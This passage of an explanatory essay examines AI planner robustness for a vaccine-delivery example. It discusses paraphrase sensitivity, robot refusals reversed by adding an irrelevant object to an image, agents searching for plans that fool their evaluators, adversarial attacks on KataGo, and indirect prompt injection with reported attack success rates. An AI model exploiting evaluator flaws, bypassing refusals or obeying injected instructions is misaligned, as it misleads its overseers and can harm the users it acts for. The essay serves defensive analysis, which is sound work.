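Suppose two planners each attempt five deliveries five times. The first always succeeds on three deliveries and always fails on the other two, so its accuracy is 60 percent and its consistency is 1. The second succeeds in three runs out of five on every delivery, so its accuracy is also 60 percent, but its consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. The agency could use the first planner and handle the two difficult deliveries by hand, but it couldn't predict which deliveries the second would fail on a given run. If either planner's accuracy fell to 48 percent when the tasks were paraphrased, its prompt robustness would be 0.8.

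Both measures can make a planner look more reliable than it is. With only five runs per task, a planner that succeeds at random half the time has an average consistency of 0.2 rather than 0. Prompt robustness compares overall accuracy, so it can miss changes on individual tasks. A planner that completes deliveries 1, 2 and 3 with the original wording, and 3, 4 and 5 with a paraphrase, gets a perfect 1 although the outcome changed on four of the five deliveries.

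Some of the paraphrases also change the task. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one of its paraphrases names Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. In another sample, from a set of rewordings not used in the main results, a traveller who "would like to depart after 11 AM" becomes one who wants "nothing before 11 AM". This turns a preference into a requirement, so a planner given the second version would be right to rule out a cheap flight at 10:45.

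Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in every model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action across runs but perform them in a different order. The order may not matter in a web search, but it does in a delivery, where a truck has to load the vaccine before it crosses the bridge.

Sensitivity to paraphrases varied widely between models. Most leading models lost little accuracy on the customer-service tasks, but several lost a lot on the GAIA questions. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading does limited damage in customer service because the agent has few valid sequences of actions to choose from, while in a research question it can start the agent on a different search. By that reasoning, a planner with a fixed list of deliveries and trucks should be less sensitive to wording than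 one that also decides what to look up. Most models handled failed tools and changed data formats well, so those that had trouble with paraphrases were not generally fragile.

An agency may not be able to identify bad plans by asking the planner how confident it is. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent for its confidence after every task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially in Anthropic's Claude family, but agents were still overconfident on the customer-service tasks. On GAIA, recent models were no better than older ones at reporting higher confidence on the tasks they had got right. A planner's average confidence may therefore roughly match its success rate even when its confidence in each plan doesn't show which ones are bad. The newest models in the study date from spring 2026, so current ones may be better.

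### Irrelevant details

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including the more recent GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 25 professional tasks from banking, consulting and law and 25 tasks that involve long sequences of software tools. They then removed information, added irrelevant information or introduced errors, one change at a time. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on the professional tasks and from 25.0 to 18.4 on the software tasks. These drops reflect more than a lack of robustness to description, because some of the changes alter what the agent should do. If the request omits a number that the agent needs, for example, the agent should ask for it rather than carry on as before.

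Only the irrelevant additions, such as the paragraph about the bridge's history, leave the task exactly the same. Yet among the five models with detailed results, these additions did more harm on the professional tasks than omissions or errors. On the software tasks, omissions did the most harm.

A model's general ability only weakly predicted how much of its score it lost. GPT-5.6-Sol lost 6 percent of its score on the professional tasks, and Claude Opus 5 lost 16 percent. Two versions of DeepSeek-V4 with almost equal scores on a general ability index lost 4 percent and 47 percent. Comparisons between particular models are uncertain because each model attempted each version of a task only once. Still, an agency would be unwise to treat a model's high ranking as a reason to skip its own tests.

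Xu and colleagues also read the reasoning in 30 cases where the weaker of the two DeepSeek models succeeded on the original task and failed on the changed one. In 27 of them, the reasoning contained no expression of doubt, so a supervisor looking for one would have missed those failures.

Pictures can contain irrelevant details too. Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026), in *Refusals That Bend*, tested Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a model that plans for robots from a picture, an instruction and a list of safety rules. They took 846 unsafe tasks that the model had refused, used an image editor to add one everyday object to each picture, and asked again. For example, the model refused to put travel bags beside a fire exit, but planned the task after they added an orange to the scene.

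They tried about 20 objects for each task, and at least one object reversed the refusal in 20.2 percent of tasks. A given object reversed it 5.68 percent of the time, compared with 0.24 percent when they asked again with the original picture. If every refusal had a 0.24 percent chance of reversing, asking 20 times with the original picture would reverse about 5 percent of refusals at least once. So chance can account for some of the 20.2 percent, but probably not most of it.

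Objects from a fixed list worked nearly as well as objects chosen for the task, which suggests that the weakness lies in the task rather than the object. The refusals that changed most easily concerned hazards that a planner could recognize only by combining the instruction with the picture. For example, "Park the truck by the side door" sounds harmless unless the picture shows that ambulances use that door. Refusals that depend on making this connection seem to be fragile.

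### Restating the task and comparing plans

The most direct remedy is to have the model restate the task in familiar terms before it plans. After o4-mini replaced the misleading names with its own, its success at walking up to an object rose from 60 percent to 98 percent, almost as high as with the original names. In Blocks World, its success rose from 40 percent to 64 percent and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 33 percent to 55 percent, but both models recovered less than half of the loss. Obadinma and Zhu also told the models that the names were corrupted. A planner in ordinary use would get no such warning, so it would have to restate every task or recognise the problem itself.

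Restating a task is safest if the model only suggests new names and an ordinary program substitutes them. As long as the new names are all different, even badly chosen ones leave the task unchanged, and the program can translate the plan back exactly. If the model rewrites the whole description, it may leave out a detail, such as when a bridge closes, and a plan that is valid for the new description may then fail when carried out.

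*MobiAgent* (2026) applies a similar idea to the plan itself by requiring its planner for household robots to write each step in a short, fixed form, such as "pick up bottle of beer from fridge". This kept the number of steps stable across three wordings of each task, though that doesn't guarantee that the plans work.

Another remedy is to plan from several paraphrases and compare the results. Suppose a planner returns a valid plan for 80 percent of wordings. If its failures are independent, at least three plans out of five are valid about 94 percent of the time. The agency still has to recognise the valid ones. It can't take the most common plan, because all five may differ in harmless ways. It could compare the decisions that matter, such as when the truck crosses the bridge and how many boxes each clinic gets, or use a validator if it has a formal description of the task.

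If a planner's plans agree across five wordings of a task, that is good evidence that the wording made no difference, but much weaker evidence that the plans are right. A planner with the wrong closing time for a bridge, for example, will probably use that time under every wording, so all five plans will agree and fail.

Disagreement is more useful, but models are so inconsistent that plans can differ even when the wording stays the same. The agency should therefore also run the original request several times, just as Lin and colleagues asked again with the original picture. If those plans differ as much as the plans from the paraphrases, the planner is inconsistent and rewording the request won't help. If the plans differ only between wordings, the request may be ambiguous. When one paraphrase leads to a delivery on Wednesday morning and another to one on Wednesday night, the dispatcher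 should ask the clinic what it meant by "by Wednesday".

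## Robustness to the planner's own search

A planner can return a worse plan because it searched longer. Most planners compare many candidate plans and return the one that an evaluator scores highest, but every evaluator makes some mistakes. A plan can score highest because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, and a longer search finds more plans of both kinds. A planner is robust to its own search if comparing more plans never lowers the true value of the plan it returns.

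### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the health agency's evaluator estimates how many hours each plan would save compared with an average plan for the same delivery. Plan i would really save μ_i hours. The estimate is V_i = μ_i + ε_i, where the error ε_i is zero on average, so the evaluator isn't biased for or against any plan. The planner chooses plan c, the one with the highest estimate.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the agency should still expect plan c to fall short of its estimate. To see why, let b be the plan that is truly best. Plan c has the highest estimate, so V_c is at least as high as V_b. The estimate for b is right on average, and no plan is better than b. So

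E[V_c] ≥ E[V_b] = μ_b ≥ E[μ_c],

where E means the average over the evaluator's possible errors. The chosen plan's estimate is too high on average unless no other plan can ever outscore the best one.

The size of the gap depends on how many plans the planner compares. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the errors in their estimates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The planner then picks the plan with the most favorable error. In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, there are three plans and the chosen plan's estimate is 0.85s too high on average. With 10 plans it is about 1.5s too high, with 100 about 2.5s and with 1,000 about 3.2s. If s is one hour, a planner that compares 1,000 equally good plans will overestimate the time saved by its chosen plan by more than three hours on average, even though that plan saves no time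 compared with the others.

The gap is smaller when some plans are clearly better than others, because errors then less often change which plan is chosen. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a mistake in the original simulation and replaces some of the figures, but this pattern remains.

Their remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agency already knows about plans in general. If true savings follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, the best guess at a plan's true saving is

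E[μ | V] = τ² / (τ² + s²) × V.

When true savings vary as much as the errors do (τ = s), the agency should halve every estimate. If the planner compares 100 plans and both standard deviations are one hour, the highest estimate will average about 3.5 hours and that plan's true saving about 1.8, so halving the estimate removes the gap on average.

Halving every estimate doesn't change the ranking. The correction changes the choice only when the typical error is larger for some plans than for others. Suppose a familiar route is estimated to save 2 hours, with a typical error of half an hour, and an untried route is estimated to save 3 hours, with a typical error of 2 hours. If τ is 1 hour, the corrected savings are 1.6 hours and 0.6 hours, so the agency should take the familiar route.

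The agency also has to estimate τ. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which also estimates the spread of true values from the data. For example, if the estimates have a variance of 2 and the errors have a variance of 1, the remaining variance of 1 must come from the true savings.

### When a few errors are very large

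When errors are normally distributed with the same spread for every plan, the curse makes the agency overestimate its plan but doesn't make the plan worse. Such a planner is robust to its own search, because the true saving keeps rising as it compares more plans, though only half as fast as the estimate.

That changes if the evaluator occasionally makes a huge mistake. Suppose it uses arrival times but ignores dates. A plan that reaches the last clinic at 9 in the morning on the third day misses the deadline by an hour, but the evaluator treats it as arriving on the second day and scores it as saving 20 hours. If the evaluator misjudges one plan in 1,000 this way, the planner will choose such a plan whenever its search includes one.

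| Plans compared | Estimated saving of the best sound plan | Its true saving | Chance that the planner picks a late plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 1% |
| 100 | 3.5 hours | 1.8 hours | 10% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 hours | 2.3 hours | 63% |
| 10,000 | 5.4 hours | 2.7 hours | almost 100% |

Going from 100 plans to 1,000 gains half an hour when all goes well, and makes a missed deadline six times as likely.

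Statisticians call errors heavy-tailed when very large ones are much more common than a normal distribution implies. Under a normal distribution, an error of more than five standard deviations in a plan's favour occurs about once in 3.5 million plans. With heavy tails, halving the estimates no longer works. Suppose the typical error is an hour for 999 plans in every 1,000 and 30 hours for the other one. If the evaluator estimates that a plan will save 3 hours, the agency should expect it to save about 1.5. If the estimate is 10 hours, the agency should expect less than a minute, because an estimate that high is almost certainly one of the bad ones. The plan with the lower estimate is therefore the better choice.

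The right correction depends on how often the evaluator makes very large errors, which is hard to learn from a few hundred ordinary plans. If the agency underestimates how often these errors occur, a wide search will find the plans for which its correction is too weak.

### Plans that fool the evaluator

The search found the errors described so far by accident. In 2022 the AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued that the problem becomes much worse when a capable agent's only aim is a high score. Such an agent has a reason to look for inputs that fool the evaluator, since those may well be the easiest way to get a very high score.

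They illustrated this with two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard and behave well at school. "Value-child" cares about working hard and behaving well. "Evaluation-child" cares only about how highly his mother would rate his plans, according to his model of her. At first the two behave alike. Then evaluation-child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that his model of her gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve spending time near the teacher, so he works a little less and spends more time in the gym. As he gets cleverer he finds larger errors in the model, until perhaps some meaningless scribble on a blackboard gets a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Value-child has no reason to look for the scribble, though he might be just as clever.

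Turner and Baker objected to any design in which the score is the main or only thing the agent pursues, but not to every use of scores. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not in evaluation-child's position, because he wants to have fun and uses the score as a guide. They also criticised the idealised planner that scores every possible plan and picks the highest-scoring one, since those plans include all the ones that would fool the evaluator.

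Turner and Baker argued that even if judging a plan is easier than making one, this doesn't protect an evaluator from a planner that knows how it works and tailors plans to it. Turner put the chance that nobody will train an evaluator secure against an equally intelligent agent at about 95 percent, and at about 90 percent even if the evaluator is somewhat more intelligent. They thought simple goals wouldn't help much, because a clever enough agent could fool even an evaluator that counts diamonds, which is easier than judging what is good for people.

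### Would instilled values be safer?

Turner and Baker proposed instead building agents that, like value-child, pursue the goal itself. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that this carries a similar risk, because the people who instil the values can also make mistakes. If they reward an agent for making diamonds but don't notice that it once put a picture of diamonds in front of the camera, the agent may come to value pictures of diamonds. Similarly, the mother in the story could end up with a child who values difficult work for its own sake and keeps enrolling in harder courses while getting worse grades.

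Shah also thought the evaluator was more likely to succeed than Turner and Baker suggested. It only needs to be good enough that the agent can't exploit its remaining errors. It could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself, and reject any plan that involved looking for errors in the evaluator.

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, argued that the two designs have the same problem in different places. An agent that values diamonds directly will pursue diamonds as it understands them. If its understanding differs from its programmer's, it may find a plan that it considers a brilliant way to make diamonds but the programmer considers an exploit. The conflict between them remains, but "off-stage". Byrnes suggested that Turner's real objection was to simple evaluators that nobody updates and that have to judge an enormous range of plans. Turner later attributed much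 of their disagreement to his own unclear writing.

Turner replied to Shah that values can be slightly wrong without ruining the outcome. Someone who prefers white diamonds to pink ones will still make diamonds, while an agent that cares only about scores may make none. Value-child would also try to avoid being fooled, because a plan that tricks him leaves him working less. Shah answered that an agent with instilled values must also guard against errors. For instance, if it can make diamonds more cheaply by letting in impurities, it has to work out how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond.

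Another commenter, Wei Dai, doubted that considering fewer plans would be enough, because people consider very few and still talk themselves into cults and disastrous ideologies. He also warned that an agent that doesn't search for the best plan may lose out to a competitor's agent that does.

Shah and Byrnes seem right that no design removes the gap between what people want and what the system pursues, but designs differ in how hard the system searches for plans that exploit it. The agency's date error does little harm if the planner drafts three sensible routes and scores them, but a lot of harm if someone trains the planner for weeks to maximise the score. Exploiting such errors doesn't require the superhuman intelligence of the thought experiment. METR's staff already have to correct the scores of agents that passed tests by exploiting the scoring method.

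### Exploitable helpers

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, made a related argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most proposals for making an advanced AI system safe use other AI systems to train it or check it. FAR.AI calls these helpers. A reward model, which learns from people's judgements to score another model's outputs, is one example. The argument has three steps:

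1. All current machine learning systems that do anything difficult have flaws that a moderately well-resourced opponent can exploit.
2. Training a system to score well with a helper rewards it for exploiting the helper's flaws.
3. The training can therefore succeed by the helper's standards without making the system safe.

The risk depends on how people use the helper. FAR.AI rates it as high when the helper's score is the training target. It rates the risk as low to medium when the main system only imitates examples, because copying too closely is a fairly harmless failure, and when the helper only audits a finished system.

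But even an audit can become a target for optimization. A laboratory that has spent a lot of money on a system is unlikely to abandon it after one failed check, and will probably adjust the training and try again. The same could happen at the agency. Suppose a final check wrongly passes one bad plan in 100, and the dispatcher keeps submitting new plans until one passes. If the first 100 plans are all bad, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them will pass.

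An evaluator that people keep retraining is more likely to withstand the planner's search, since they can correct it when the planner starts to exploit it. But FAR.AI notes that even reward models updated this way gave high scores to gibberish. Correction also works only if people notice the exploit in time, and some plans win human approval without helping anyone.

### Evidence from Go

The best evidence for the first step comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. KataGo, a free Go program, is a planner with a learned evaluator. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from each position, and its search examines the positions that might follow. The search uses the exact rules of Go, so KataGo's world model has no errors.

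*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network but not see inside it, and it played thousands of games against a fixed copy. Its training took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97 percent of games against a version that searched enough to be superhuman.

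The opponent plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones. KataGo does not detect that the ring is in danger until it is too late to save it. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat KataGo.

More search helped KataGo, but the opponent still won 72 percent of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. An earlier attack, which got KataGo to end the game while it was behind, worked 99.9 percent of the time against the program without search, but FAR.AI reports that examining just 32 positions was enough to stop the attack. Looking ahead corrects an evaluator's mistake if the mistake soon becomes obvious on the board. It doesn't reliably correct the misjudgement of rings, because KataGo also misjudges many of the positions it looks ahead to.

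A Go player faces an opponent who is trying to win, whereas nobody at the agency planning a delivery wants to fool the evaluator. But any process that rewards high scores can exploit an evaluator's flaws, even if nobody intends it to. According to FAR.AI, an opponent that started from random play was beating KataGo decisively after as little as 0.3 percent of KataGo's own training time. The Go results are weaker evidence about a planner that compares 50 plans once and was never trained against its evaluator, because the Go opponent had many games in which to find the flaw.

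### Attempts to repair the evaluator

KataGo's developer began adding examples of the ring attack to its training in December 2022. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new opponents against each defended program.

The extra examples cut the original opponent's win rate to zero. After further training, which took 8 percent of the computing power used for the defence, that opponent won 92 percent of games with only a slightly different ring. Another opponent found an unrelated trick that makes KataGo pointlessly give away two stones, and won 91 percent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. A third opponent won 56 percent of games against the strongest KataGo network of May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

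For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an opponent and training KataGo to beat it, repeating this for nine rounds. The final program reliably beat the opponents from earlier rounds. But a new opponent, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the program, beat it 81 percent of the time when the program searched 512 positions per move.

Finally, they trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate any two points on the board directly. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs all used convolutional networks, which look for local patterns. The new program had the same weakness. *Adversarial policies in Go* rates the new program just below superhuman strength and lists five other programs that are vulnerable to rings, including Leela Zero and FineArt. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the common cause is training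 by self-play, because a program that only plays itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

The defences made attacks harder, as opponents needed more training to beat the defended programs and won less often when those programs searched deeply. But the programs learned to recognise particular rings rather than the general danger, which a novice can grasp from a short explanation. An agency that repairs its evaluator one mistake at a time may have the same problem. After it fixes the evaluator's errors with dates, the search may expose another error in how the evaluator handles the night the clocks change.

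Planners that use a learned world model score each plan by its predicted results, so a search can favour plans whose results the model predicts wrongly. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) turns this kind of search into a test for models that have learned chess from sequences of moves. In one version, an attacker chooses the legal move that makes the model most likely to reply with an illegal one. Another version uses a probe, a small program that reads the board position from the model's internal state. The attacker then chooses the legal move after which the probe is most wrong about where the pieces are. An agency could test its planner similarly by searching for possible truck movements after which the world model predicts something impossible. A test on last year's deliveries would miss errors that only unusual plans bring out.

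### If no evaluator is fully robust

In 2023, FAR.AI roughly estimated a 20 percent chance that people would solve the problem before AI transforms society, a 45 percent chance that they would solve it afterward, and a 35 percent chance that they never would. It counted the problem as solved if nobody can in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This is a low bar, since an AI system that opponents can trick into giving up 10 percent too much in a trade would still pass.

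If nobody solves this problem, a high score will never be enough reason to trust a plan found by searching hard for high scores. The agency would need evidence that the search could not influence, such as a score from a second evaluator that it uses only once. It would also have to limit the harm that a badly overrated plan can do, for example by keeping some vaccine at the depot. FAR.AI favours research on such methods, which it calls fault-tolerant, because they could work even if every component is exploitable.

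The outlook would be worse for powerful AI systems in general, because a hostile state or another AI system could trick even a well-intentioned system into harmful acts. FAR.AI suggests that peace might then depend on the threat of retaliation, on agreements between AI systems not to exploit each other, or on one system being so far ahead that it can defend itself against the rest. It points out that retaliation is a poor deterrent when nobody can tell who attacked.

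Some evaluators are still useful. Perfect play is possible in noughts and crosses, and a program that checks plans against a formal description leaves far fewer errors for the search to find than a learned score does. For other evaluators, the practical problem is getting some of the benefit of search without finding the evaluator's worst mistakes.

### Staying close to ordinary plans

One way is to penalise unusual plans. The agency first needs a source of ordinary plans, such as a language model that has learned from dispatchers' past work. Let P(x) be the probability that this source produces plan x, and Q(x) the probability that the new planner does. The usual measure of the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

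D = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)).

The planner then maximises its average score minus βD, where β sets the strength of the penalty. To do this, it chooses each plan with probability proportional to P(x)e^(V(x)/β). A higher score makes a plan more likely, but a rare plan needs a much higher score than a common one to be equally likely. If the evaluator's errors on ordinary plans are normal with standard deviation s, it overrates the planner's choices by at most s√(2D) on average, however the planner searches.

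There is no such limit when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose only one ordinary plan in a million has the date flaw, with its false saving of 20 hours. If β is 2 hours, the planner picks a flawed plan about 2 percent of the time. If β is 1 hour, which is a weaker penalty, it does so more than 99 percent of the time. The agency can't rely on the stronger penalty, because a larger error would overwhelm it too. The stronger penalty also reduces the real savings from plans without the flaw, from an average of one hour to half an hour.

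Quantilizing gives a firmer guarantee. The agency draws a large number of ordinary plans, ranks them by score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random. No plan is then more than 1/q times as likely to be picked as it would be in a random draw from the ordinary plans. Quantilized plans therefore cause at most 1/q times as much harm on average as ordinary plans, no matter how badly the evaluator errs.

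For example, if one ordinary plan in 1,000 has the date flaw and the planner samples from the top 1 percent, it picks a late plan 10 percent of the time. If it took the single best of 1,000 plans, it would pick a late one 63 percent of the time. Sampling reduces the time saved only modestly, since a sound plan from the top 1 percent actually saves about 1.9 hours on average, compared with 2.3 hours for the best of 1,000. Sampling from the top 10 percent lowers the risk to 1 percent and the saving to 1.2 hours.

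The guarantee depends on how good the ordinary plans are. Turner and Baker asked where these plans would come from and whether a safe cut-off would exist. If they are random sequences of actions, almost all of them are useless. If they come from past dispatchers' work, they may include no good plan for an emergency that no dispatcher has faced. The agency also has to apply the method to whole plans. It would lose the guarantee if it sampled from the better half of the available actions at each of 84 steps, because that could make a bad plan 2⁸⁴ times as likely.

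### Using several evaluators

Another remedy is to score each plan with several evaluators and use the lowest score. A bad plan then ranks first only if all of them overrate it. If three evaluators each overrate one plan in 1,000, and their errors are independent, all three will overrate only one plan in a billion. A less strict version takes the average score and subtracts a penalty that grows with the disagreement between evaluators.

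But evaluators that learned from the same data tend to share mistakes. If a tenth of the flaws that get past one evaluator get past all of them, one plan in 10,000 will be flawed and still pass, no matter how many evaluators the agency adds. A search through 10,000 plans would then have a 63 percent chance of including at least one such plan.

Results from Go programs suggest that both effects are real. FAR.AI reports that the opponent trained against KataGo won only about 3 percent of games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, so a second program would have caught most of its tricks. But after a few games of trial and error, a Go player on the research team was often beating Leela Zero with the same strategy. The programs shared the underlying weakness, and adapting the strategy to another program took little effort. Using several evaluators therefore protects better against accidental errors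 than against a planner trained on their combined score.

Using the lowest score also has a drawback. Evaluators' scores differ most on unfamiliar plans, so the planner will tend to reject a new route even when it is better. Some of the evaluators should work in very different ways. For the date flaw, a short program that computes the arrival time would help more than ten further models trained on the same records.

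### Searching less

The simplest remedy is to compare fewer plans, or to stop at the first one that seems good enough. With 10 plans instead of 1,000, the chance of picking a late plan falls from 63 percent to 1 percent, and the true saving falls from 2.3 hours to 1.1. When the vaccine can't be replaced, the lower risk justifies the smaller saving.

The number of plans a planner considers is a poor measure of search, though, if it has trained on the evaluator's scores. Training may involve millions of attempts, from which the planner can learn to propose an exploit on its first try. Shah made this point about agents that consider only two or three plans, arguing that their safety depends on where those plans came from. Stopping at a good-enough score doesn't remove the problem either, because a badly overrated plan passes any threshold that a good plan could.

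Limiting the planner's search can also leave errors undetected. KataGo did better against its attackers when it searched further ahead, because the extra search tested its evaluations against the rules of the game. Comparing more plans gives a faulty evaluator more chances to err, but following one plan further can expose the error if the world model is accurate. The agency should therefore compare fewer plans and check the chosen one in more detail. Working through it hour by hour, with dates, would show that the truck arrives on the wrong day.

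## Robustness to hostile text

A planner that reads web pages, messages or the output of other software may follow instructions that a stranger has put there, which is called prompt injection. *GPT-Red* (2026), a study of automated attacks, distinguishes a direct form, in which the user types the hostile text, from an indirect form, in which the text is in outside material that an agent reads while it works. Planners mostly face the indirect form, which can make them act against users who have done nothing wrong.

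Suppose the weather page that the health agency relies on contains a hidden instruction for any AI system that reads it. If the planner obeys, it might send the truck with 20 boxes of vaccine to a thief, or email the clinics' patient lists to a stranger. The attacker doesn't need to know that the agency exists. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 report on the model's safety tests, gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which threatens every agent that summarises one of those inboxes. Any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is exposed to such attacks.

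### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model reads the developer's rules, the dispatcher's request and the weather report as a single sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to obey some parts and not others. But this is only a learned tendency, and any word in the weather report can still affect which action the model proposes next.

Most planning software doesn't have this problem. A PDDL description keeps the goal and the facts in separate places, so a classical planner treats a fact such as `(open bridge)` only as a fact. An attacker who controls that fact can make it false but can't turn it into a new goal.

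The model can't simply ignore the weather report, because the agency wants the report to affect the plan. The report should change the planner's beliefs about the bridge but not its goal. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) makes a matching distinction between attacks that take over the agent's control flow, so that it does a different task, and attacks that corrupt the data flow, so that it does the right task with false information. Sending the truck to a thief is the first kind of attack, and a false report that the bridge is shut is the second.

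The agency may not notice either kind. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, trying to hijack an agent without its user noticing. Every model failed at least once, so a dispatcher can't rule out an attack by reading the planner's report.

### What a secure planner would guarantee

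Untrusted text should be able to fill in values in a plan, such as a departure time, but not to change which actions the planner takes or where data goes. To state this exactly, let t be everything the agency trusts, such as the dispatcher's request and its own list of addresses, and let u be everything else the planner reads. Let A(t, u) be the list of actions the planner takes, including the destination of every truck and message but leaving out harmless values such as times. The planner is secure if

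A(t, u) = A(t, u′) for all u and u′.

Computer scientists call this property noninterference. It comes from information-flow security, the study of how information moves through a program. The field is best known for keeping secrets, which requires that changing a secret not change anything an outsider can see. The agency needs protection in both directions, to keep hostile text from steering the truck and patient lists from reaching strangers.

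A program can enforce such rules by attaching a label to each piece of data and passing that label on to anything computed from it. If the program computes a departure time from the agency's own timetable and an untrusted web page, it labels the result untrusted too.

Even permitted values can do harm. If the departure time must be one of the 192 quarter-hours in the 48-hour period, an attacker can still pick a bad one, but can do nothing else. A free-text note to the driver is much more dangerous because it can contain a new instruction, which the driver or another language model may follow.

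### Training models to resist

The first group of remedies trains the model to ignore instructions in outside material, without changing the planner's design. *GPT-Red* describes a large-scale version, in which researchers train one model to invent attacks and use those attacks to train other models.

Resistance has improved quickly. In August 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on the first attempt, 33.6 percent within 10 attempts and 63 percent within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded 99 percent of the time, so the model must have resisted some attacks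 consistently. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, attacks still succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on the first attempt and 78.6 percent within 200 attempts.

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 reports much lower rates for only some kinds of work. The safeguards in the table are programs that check incoming text for injected instructions. In the browsing test, a second program also blocked dangerous actions.

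| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, with safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

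Fable 5.1 also did well on a fixed set of 1,804 attacks from public competitions. The attacks succeeded 0.1 percent of the time on one attempt and 1.0 percent within 15. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2 percent of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24 and 53 percent against most others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Claude Opus 5 on every injection test.

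The two coding results show how much a success rate depends on the attacker. The model and the 40 scenarios were the same in both, but longer training on more varied attacks made the attacker six times as successful. Anthropic considers this test harsher than real life, because the attacker practised on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. These obstacles offer less protection to a planner that anyone can buy, since an attacker can buy it too and practise in private.

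Fable 5.1 didn't write all of the answers, because filters pass requests that seem related to hacking or biology to an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, the filters passed on about 64 percent of requests. Fable 5.1 answered the remaining 2,826, and none of those led to a successful attack. Those requests may have been easier to resist, since the filters don't pick requests at random, but the result suggests that Fable 5.1 is much safer than the whole system. Delivery planning should rarely trigger the filters, so the agency's risk may be closer to the lower rates in the table.

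Such details can change a published figure considerably. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported a success rate of 0.56 percent for the earlier coding attacker. The September card, the first to count answers from the older model, reports 2.68 percent.

### Is the problem nearly solved?

In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that prompt injection is "approaching solved" and that in practice people can assume nobody will hijack their agents this way. He also warns that attackers adapt and that a 0.1 percent success rate is very different from zero. If 1,000 attempts each have an independent 0.1 percent chance of success, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be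 fully solved.

A test in which no attack succeeds doesn't rule out later failures. If none succeeds in 110 scenarios, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be almost 3 percent. The browsing attacks were also developed against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, rather than against the safeguards that stopped them. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *PIArena* that many defences looked effective at first but proved much weaker against more varied attacks and tasks.

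Mowshowitz would like users to be able to have a task fail rather than go to a weaker model. This seems right for the health agency, because a dispatcher can replace a missing plan in an hour but can't recover stolen vaccine. The planner would need to tell someone that it has stopped.

### When more training attacks make a weaker defence

Training on more attacks can also give less protection. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment from November in which researchers from universities in Canada, China and Sweden used two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small language model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith compromised 69 percent of the tasks with 7,132 successful attacks, and RL-Hammer compromised 33 percent with 4,282.

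The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. In the worst case, the attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection, and on 11 against the other copy. Training on the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups they tried.

Even the weaker copy resisted attacks on more than half of the 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them against the untrained model. So its lower score doesn't mean that the training was worse than none. The difference of eight tasks could also be partly due to chance, and the two collections differed in more than size because they came from different tools.

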